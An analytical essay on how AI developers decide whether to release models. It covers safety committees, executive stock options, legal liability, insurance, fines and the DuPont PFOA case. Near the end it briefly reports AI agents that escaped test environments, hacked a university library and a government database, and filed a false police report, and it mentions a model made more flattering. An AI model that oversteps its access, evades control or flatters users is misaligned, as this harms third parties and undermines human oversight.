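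At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and the company's leaders would decide, but the committee could then halt the release directly. A chief executive who launched anyway would put the business in breach of its contract with the nonprofit. The attorneys general could also sue. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, whose office monitors OpenAI every quarter, said, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to" (Delaware Public Media, 2025). A lawsuit would probably come after the launch, so it would work mainly as a threat.

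On paper, OpenAI's structure allows it to stop a launch faster than Anthropic's does. OpenAI's nonprofit can also appoint and remove every director of the business, while Anthropic's Trust chooses only a majority. But most of the people who control OpenAI's nonprofit also run the business. Anthropic intends its trustees to be independent, and they have no financial interest in a launch.

The easiest way to stop a release is still to convince the people who would otherwise approve it. OpenAI's staff got further with their objection to GPT-6.1 Astra than in this example because management agreed with them, so the objection may never have had to reach the committee.

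OpenAI said the earlier GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating required stronger safeguards, but the company's Preparedness Framework did not yet specify them. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised them. The committee could still refuse a release, but it had no written standard that management had to meet.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other large American developers leave the decision to their own executives. In the frameworks they published in February 2025, Google DeepMind assigned the review of dangerous models to internal councils, including one on artificial general intelligence. Microsoft gave the final decision to executive officers or people they appoint. At Meta, a leadership team could ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the model.

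None of the three gave a body outside management a veto. Shareholders would struggle to impose one on Google or Meta, because Alphabet's founders and Mark Zuckerberg control most of the votes in their companies.

These arrangements may work well when executives are cautious. A large company can delay a model when it wants to. In 2025, for example, Meta delayed Behemoth, its biggest Llama model, because engineers doubted that it was good enough, according to the Wall Street Journal. Because the concern was quality, the delay is weak evidence of what Meta would do with a very capable model that put outsiders at risk.

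### When companies go round a safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell testified that Microsoft used GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it. The New York Times had published a similar account in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that account, then confirmed that it had run a small test using an early version of the model without the board's prior review.

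Campbell objected because she wanted to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she did not think GPT-4 posed a huge risk. A board that lets people skip reviews of fairly safe models will find it harder to insist on them later, much as NASA's managers got used to damaged seals. The rule was also hard for OpenAI's staff to enforce in this case because another company controlled the product.

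The second account concerns Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

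Musk's lawyers went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, probably referring to the same episode. Murati's answer supports the claim that Altman gave a false reason for skipping a review, but it doesn't establish that the model was released without one. Murati and Musk both run companies that compete with OpenAI, but Murati was under oath and could have been charged with perjury for a false statement.

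David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, told the court that if the allegation was true, the board could not accept the conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The principle is sound regardless of his fee, because a manager who skips a review doesn't yet know whether the model is safe. If boards punish managers only after a disaster, most of those who skip reviews will go unpunished.

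OpenAI's board tried to impose a consequence in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Natasha McCauley, then a director, testified that the board's concerns included lies and resistance to oversight. But many employees objected, and OpenAI brought Altman back within days. McCauley and another independent director then resigned. Campbell worried that the new directors had less safety experience.

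OpenAI's board had complaints about Altman that went well beyond one launch, and staff may have had good reasons to want him back. But the board had clear legal authority to remove him and still could not make the decision last. If most of a company's researchers will leave with the chief executive, directors have to weigh enforcing the rule against losing the company.

Breaking a written rule doesn't always carry a legal penalty either. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Breaking these rules can lead to penalties in California, but Not For Private Gain found them weaker than the Preparedness Framework because they lack the promise to stop development at Critical capability and largely apply to models used outside the company. OpenAI therefore faces the clearest legal risk for breaking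 the weaker set of rules.

### Can the company afford to stop?

The legal power to delay a launch does little good if the delay would ruin the company. The 90-day delay that Sharma uses as a test would cost about $1.3 billion at an illustrative $100 million a week.

That is less than 1% of the $146.6 billion Anthropic had available in September 2026. Even at $400 million a week, a rough figure based on Anthropic's recent growth, the delay would cost $5.1 billion, or 3.5% of that total.

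OpenAI has less room to absorb further losses. Its operating loss in 2025 was about $400 million a week, so losing another $100 million a week would increase the loss by a quarter. It would probably still survive 90 days of this if its investors stayed patient.

Promises to customers could constrain a company more, since customers may demand compensation if a launch is delayed. The company can reduce this cost by not announcing a date until the tests are finished. It can also write contracts that promise access to its best available model instead of a specific new one.

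Market position is probably the most important limit for Anthropic. If a 90-day delay permanently sent 2% of its $68 billion in yearly revenue to rivals, the company would lose about $1.4 billion every year, on top of a one-time loss of $1.3 billion from the delay itself. Investors' reactions could be larger still. A 1% fall in the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, more than ten times the direct cost.

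A cash reserve can't prevent those losses, but a company with $146.6 billion would find it hard to claim that it had to launch.

Meta's rules on scam advertising seem to have limited how much revenue safety staff could give up. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to an internal document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million of the $90 billion it earned in the first half of 2025. Meta replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. It also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

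If it was a limit, it would stop the team from removing more advertisements even when doing so would prevent far more harm than it cost. A similar limit on delays at Anthropic would let the company give up about $25 million a quarter. If a delay cost $100 million a week, safety staff would use that up in less than two days.

The advertising case concerns an existing business, not the release of an AI model. But it raises the question of whether any AI company's budget or revenue forecast assumes a maximum cost for safety. A safety team could have full formal authority to stop a launch and still know that it must never delay one for more than a day or two.

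### What do executives gain from waiting?

The people who approve releases often own shares or options in the company. An option lets its holder buy a share later at a price fixed today. The holder gains if the share price rises and can leave the option unused if it falls.

Stock options can make a rushed launch attractive to executives even when it is bad for shareholders. Suppose a share costs $100 and executives have options to buy at that price. If the company waits, the share will be worth $105. If it launches now, the share has an even chance of rising to $130 or falling to $60, so its expected value is $95 and shareholders do better if the company waits. But an option is worth $5 if the company waits and an expected $15 if it launches now, because the executive gains $30 half the time and loses nothing otherwise.

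Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, looked for this effect in companies that make food, drugs and medical devices. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options were more likely to have to recall products for safety reasons. The link was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company or had run it for a long time.

The exception for founders matters because they still run several leading AI companies. A founder may care more about the company's reputation, or may own enough of it to lose a lot of money if the share price falls. The study also doesn't fully rule out the possibility that companies with riskier products choose to pay in options. Its findings are therefore a reason to look at how AI companies pay their managers, but they don't measure how much sooner options lead those companies to release models.

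When managers can sell their shares may matter as much as how many they hold. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, compared companies' spending with how many of their chief executives' shares and options were about to vest, or become free to sell. Companies cut the growth of research and capital spending in quarters when more equity was due to vest. In an earlier version of the paper, research spending grew more slowly at companies whose chief executives had a lot of vesting equity (the 75th percentile) than at those whose chief executives had little (the 25th). The difference was 0.11% of the company's assets, or 37% of the average growth in research spending.

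Boards had set most of the vesting dates years earlier, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain the pattern. This makes it stronger evidence of causation than the recall study. But the pattern is in research spending, which investors can see. Under Stein's model of short-termism, managers should be even more willing to cut testing, because it is harder for investors to see.

At an AI company that has just gone public, many of the people who influence releases may become free to sell valuable shares at around the same time. Researchers could check whether launches cluster before those dates. A board worried about this could stagger the dates, or require executives to hold their shares for several years after a launch, by which time more of any harm would have appeared.

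Companies can also tie pay to safety. In 2024, after serious security failures, Microsoft announced that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. Such a bonus shows managers that security matters, but it works only if the company measures the right thing.

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people. The company still called 2010 its best year for safety on its own statistical measures and paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. Executives later gave the safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI company that rewarded low incident counts could make the same mistake, and could also discourage staff from reporting incidents. It would do better to reward managers for finding problems before launch.

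### Speaking up and independent judgement

Staff often know about a skipped test before the board does. According to an older version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, employees can report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer also helps make the final decision on releases, so complaints about those decisions need another route. In 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting channels, let employees ask informally whether something might break the policy, and updated its rules against retaliation.

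OpenAI's history suggests why those rules matter. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. An employee with millions of dollars in shares would have faced a far more certain penalty for speaking out than a manager would have for skipping a review.

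Internal reports can't stop a release unless someone acts on them, as OpenAI's testers found with GPT-4o.

After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, whose engineers would set the engineering requirements and approve every exception. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for costs or the schedule. Managers who wanted to fly with a known fault would then have to convince engineers who gained nothing from an early launch.

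NASA set up such an authority before it resumed flights in 2005, and the shuttle completed 22 more missions without losing a crew. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The shuttle had suffered two disasters in its first 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights even if nothing had improved. NASA made many other changes at the same time.

An AI company could copy the idea by giving a technical team its own budget and the sole right to waive a required test. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the nearest recent step in November 2026. Four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI has rules for resolving disputes with them, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing what they find. Assessors with this access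 might discover a skipped test sooner than a part-time committee would. But evaluating a model is different from approving its release, and NASA's investigators wanted the same people to do both.

### Which structures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the structures by the strength of the public evidence that they can change a decision, starting with the strongest.

| Structure | Best evidence | Has it held back a release? |
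|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Sworn testimony from its chair | Yes, at least twice; the models are not public |
| Capability thresholds set in advance | OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra after it suspected a Critical result | Yes, though publicity and politics may have helped |
| Safety staff who can persuade management | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, but staff failed to move the GPT-4o date |
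| Later vesting and fewer options | Studies of companies outside AI | None known |
| Independent technical authority | An accident investigation and NASA's later record | None known at an AI company |
| Large cash reserve | Anthropic's accounts | It makes a delay affordable but can't order one |
| Protected internal reporting | Written policies | None known |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's prospectus and policy | None known |
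| Executive councils at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta | Published frameworks | None known for safety reasons |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | Testimony, and Microsoft's own admission, that a test went ahead without it | None known |

The evidence is strongest for the committee because its chair described specific delays under oath, although he was describing his own committee's work. The thresholds come next because OpenAI wrote them before it knew which model would reach them. The effect of persuasion is harder to judge because managers may have had their own reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back.

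The pay studies use far more data than the research on AI companies, but they measure recalls and research budgets. If the same pattern holds for AI, changing when executives can sell their shares could affect every release, whereas a committee can intervene only in the cases it hears about.

A structure near the bottom of the table may still influence decisions without ever blocking one. For example, Anthropic's executives might never propose a release that they expect the Trust to reject. Outsiders could tell whether the Trust had this influence only if Anthropic published the plans that its executives changed or dropped before the Trust had to vote.

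## Do lawsuits, insurance and fines make later harm count?

Courts, insurers and regulators can make a company pay for a larger share of the harm from a release, which raises *s* in the release formula, or make it pay sooner, which gives the harm more weight today. In the original example, a company that pays for a fifth of the harm tests its model for about 7 weeks. If new laws made it pay for two-fifths, it would test for about 14.

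### How harm escapes the courts

Lawsuits could in principle raise *s* to 1 without any regulator needing to understand AI. But *s* in practice is roughly the chance that victims sue and win, multiplied by the share of their losses they recover. If one harm in five leads to a successful claim for full damages, *s* is 0.2.

Many victims can't prove what caused their harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case brought by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. They will probably have to show that she followed the schedule and would have lived if she hadn't. Someone who loses money to an AI-written scam may never find out which model wrote it.

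Some victims lose too little to sue. If a model costs ten million people $50 each, the total harm is $500 million, but nobody will spend $10,000 on a lawyer to recover $50. Unless the victims can sue as a group or a government sues for them, the company pays nothing.

The harm may also exceed what the company can pay. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as one for $30,000. Similarly, a company worth $50 billion that risks causing $500 billion of harm counts at most a tenth of it. Higher damages would make no difference, because the company can't lose more than it has.

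The effect also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. The table applies both rules to the release example, assuming the $10 billion of expected harm comes from a 2% chance of a $500 billion disaster. A court would consider the company careless if it tested for less than the ideal 23 weeks.

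| What the company is worth | Testing under strict liability | Testing under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | None | None |
| $100 billion | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| $200 billion | 14 weeks | 23 weeks |
| $500 billion | 23 weeks | 23 weeks |

Under strict liability, the $200 billion company does best with 14 weeks of testing, at a cost of about $2.4 billion in lost profit and expected damages. Under negligence, it can test for 23 weeks, lose $2.3 billion in profit and owe nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Shavell found more generally that negligence gives companies that can't pay damages in full a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does.

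But a court applying this rule has to know how much testing is enough, and AI developers themselves disagree about that. A careful company also pays nothing for the harm its model still causes, so it may release a model that nobody should release.

### DuPont and the price of being caught

The chemical company DuPont used the toxic chemical PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, and released it from a plant in West Virginia for six decades. Lawsuits later exposed thousands of internal documents. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses them to reconstruct what the company knew and what its choices were worth.

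By the early 1980s, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic and built up in the body. It had tested the babies of seven exposed workers, and two had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved women out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours. In 1984 it found PFOA in local drinking water.

DuPont executives met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, burning the waste, and carrying on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using PFOA. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. DuPont kept using PFOA without an incinerator and more than doubled production.

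| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of burning the waste | $18.8 million |
| Harm to health | At least $369 million |
| Payments DuPont later made | About $100 million |

The estimate understates the harm because it covers only six diseases among 70,000 people living near the plant. Even so, the incinerator would have cost only about a twentieth of the estimated harm.

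For shareholders, the choice was between spending $18.8 million on the incinerator and risking $100 million in later payments. Polluting was cheaper if the chance of being caught and made to pay was below about 19%. Shapira and Zingales think the executives probably put it lower. In 1991, when the US environmental regulator briefly reduced its penalties for reporting chemical risks late, companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. DuPont was caught partly because its opponents hired a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies, and because its own lawyer had discussed PFOA in emails stored on company servers.

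The delay before DuPont paid greatly reduced the cost it faced. Its largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, was worth only about $31 million in 1984 at the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use. If DuPont had expected to pay the same total of about $1.1 billion immediately, polluting would have been cheaper only if the chance of being caught was below 2%. Even executives who were not unusually impatient could ignore the harm, because ordinary interest over 33 years made the later payments look small. By the time the news came out, those responsible had died, retired or escaped any mention in the press.

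The figures show that polluting could have been profitable, but not that the executives calculated this. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. The record of the 1984 meeting left out important findings and described a consensus that low exposure was safe, so the executives may have avoided thinking about the danger instead of estimating its cost.

AI companies face some lawsuits much sooner. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI about 15 months after it launched GPT-4o. A delay of a year or two only slightly reduces the weight of a payment. For sudden, visible injuries, the difficulty of proving the cause probably lowers *s* more than the delay does. Slow harms, such as damage to children's learning, look more like those from PFOA.

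Shapira and Zingales doubt that heavier penalties alone would help, because they would give companies more reason to hide what they know. They would rather reward insiders who sue on the government's behalf. They would also change the rules on interest, which could remove the benefit of delay. In the earlier example, a $100 million payment due in five years was worth only about $62 million today. If a court added interest of 10% a year from the date of the harm, the company would then owe $161 million, worth $100 million today.

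### How courts are treating AI products

The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of negligence and also claims that the company is strictly liable for selling a defective product and failing to warn users about it. The strict liability claims depend on ChatGPT counting as a product rather than a service.

Megan Garcia made a similar argument when she sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims about the chatbot's design to proceed as product liability claims. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because of the settlement, no jury decided the case and no higher court reviewed the judge's ruling.

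Lawsuits may be harder to win when a user attacks someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept this defence, companies will pay for little of the harm that users do to strangers, which customers also have the least reason to complain about.

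Social media companies also once seemed safe from such claims. In March 2026, Meta and YouTube lost a trial over whether they had designed their products to hook young users. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits Against the AI Industry* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) discusses whether AI companies will be next. In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general, who have since made many of the same claims against OpenAI.

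States can sue over harm that is too small or too scattered for individuals to pursue. Bernard and Hendrix note that Florida sued OpenAI in June, four months before the eight other states, so nine state courts will consider similar claims. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, companies could be liable for tests that go wrong as well as for releases. This would give them a reason to secure their tests but might also make them test less.

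In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over AI agents that acted without human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Few of these incidents caused losses large enough to justify a lawsuit. The nonprofits want a court order instead of damages, so they don't have to put a price on the harm, and a company could not use a lack of money as a defence.

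### Why authors received $1.5 billion

In the best-known large settlement by an AI company, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, had nothing to do with a dangerous release.

Each author had lost little, and few could have proved how much. But American copyright law lets courts award damages without proof of loss, usually at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the copying was deliberate. For 500,000 books, that means between $375 million and $75 billion. The judge had also allowed the authors to sue as a group. People harmed by a model's advice have no similar set amounts to claim, and their circumstances differ so much that courts may not let them sue together.

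Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about eight days of revenue at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026. The company was much smaller when it settled, so the payment was a greater burden then.

### Insurance against unknown risks

Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a premium that the company pays now. If an insurer charges less for models that have passed certain tests, a company that skips those tests pays more immediately. Liability insurance could therefore correct both a company's steep discounting of future losses and its inability to pay for them.

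Shavell's 1986 paper explains why this may fail. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Many people would rather buy less cover or none. If the insurer can't see how careful its customers are, insurance also makes them less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm they cause.

Insurers can't easily check whether an AI company has tested a model properly, the way they can check whether a factory has sprinklers. They also have no long record of past accidents to base premiums on. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced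 optional exclusions for generative AI.

These exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as the companies that make it. If a bank's insurer won't cover a chatbot's mistakes, the bank may ask the developer to accept the risk, or may decide not to use the chatbot. Exclusions could therefore make a large developer more careful. But if the developer can't pay either, the victims bear the loss. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what the insurance industry could cover.

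A government could instead require a company to have enough money or insurance before it takes the risk. Shavell (2005) examined these rules, which he calls minimum asset requirements. They would make companies count more of the harm, but they could also keep out small, careful companies that don't have the required money or insurance, and no developer could set aside $500 billion.

### Fines that come before the harm

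*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better: who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours lawsuits. But they couldn't pay for the worst disasters, and many victims would never sue, both of which favour rules.

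A regulator can fine a company for skipping a test even if nobody gets hurt. The fine then comes soon after the release and can be small enough for the company to pay. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported.

Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If a delay cost $400 million a week and the company were certain to receive the maximum fine by not waiting, avoiding it would justify a delay of about five weeks. If the company thought the chance was only 10%, it would justify about half a week.

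The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a company more than a fine. If a company with $68 billion in annual sales made, say, a fifth of them in Europe, a ban would cost it about $260 million in revenue a week. The loss would grow with the length of the ban, unlike a fine with a fixed maximum.

On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, so it doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission couldn't fine a company for running these tests carelessly, though it could still fine one for a careless release.

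### California and New York

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most management of AI risks was still voluntary, although a few places had begun to turn it into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect that January. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

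New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and most of its requirements are scheduled to take effect in January 2027. The act also requires developers to publish safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, while New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

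These penalties are tiny for the largest companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company that compared the penalty with the cost of delay would pay the penalty, though it might also fear the publicity or repeated violations.

The required incident reports may matter more than the fines. DuPont avoided paying for decades because only DuPont and its supplier knew what PFOA did. If an AI company must report an incident within days, victims can more easily find out what harmed them and prove it in court. This raises *s* without giving victims any new right to sue.

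A duty to report dangers can discourage a company from looking for them. American chemical law relied on companies to report damaging findings about their own products, and Shapira and Zingales argue that this gave companies a reason not to run more tests. An AI law would avoid some of this problem if it required particular tests or let outsiders do the testing.

### Who pays for safety in a supply chain?

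Many people use AI through a product that one company has built on another's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines which of the two will pay to make the model safer. In Tsoy's economic model, one provider supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each business, and the businesses decide how much safety training to add. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the business pays for the damage.

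The businesses free-ride on the provider. Suppose each wants its chatbot to have 100 units of safety training. If the provider contributes 60 units, each business adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, each adds only 20, and the chatbots are no safer than before. The provider makes them safer only if it contributes more than 100 units.

The provider may still spend too little, because it doesn't receive all the benefit. For example, extra training might cost it $6 million and save ten businesses $1 million each. If the provider could recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it would get back $5 million and lose money, so it wouldn't do the training, even though the provider and the businesses together would gain $4 million. Tsoy finds that providers invest more when they charge a subscription than when they charge per token, because per-token charges make businesses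 use the model less.

Competition generally leads businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. But very strong competition can leave businesses with too little profit to pay for safety.

If a court moves half of the businesses' existing liability to the provider, both may spend as much on safety as before, because the provider raises its fees to match. Making the provider liable on top of what the businesses already pay gives both more reason to prevent accidents. But if training can't prevent many of those accidents, the extra cost mainly shrinks the market, and safety spending can fall.

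This result holds only if businesses can pay damages. A two-person company that builds a medical app and would go bankrupt after its first lawsuit has little reason to pay for a safer model. In that case, moving the liability to a large provider raises the share of the harm that someone in the chain pays for. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes, so the analysis is of little use for judging the dangers that developers write safety frameworks to address.

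In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce safety spending as long as companies stay in the market, though very strict standards can drive companies out. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, however, weak standards could make AI less safe. Tsoy's calculations assume perfect enforcement, which no regulator has achieved.

### Do customers reward safety?

Research on pollution gives only limited support to the idea that customers will reliably pay more for safe products, leaving courts and regulators with less to do. Shapira and Zingales cite evidence that some consumers turn away from companies after pollution scandals, but also studies that find little lasting damage to polluters' reputations. They conclude that reputation deters harm best when the harm is immediate, certain and falls on a few people. DuPont was one of America's most admired companies throughout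 the years it was polluting the water.

The same distinction applies to AI. A business that uses a chatbot to serve customers sees the chatbot's mistakes quickly and can switch to another model. In Tsoy's model, businesses will pay more for a safer model because they bear the cost of accidents. But ordinary users can prefer a less safe product when its faults are pleasant. For example, OpenAI's trial users liked the April 2025 update that made its model more flattering.
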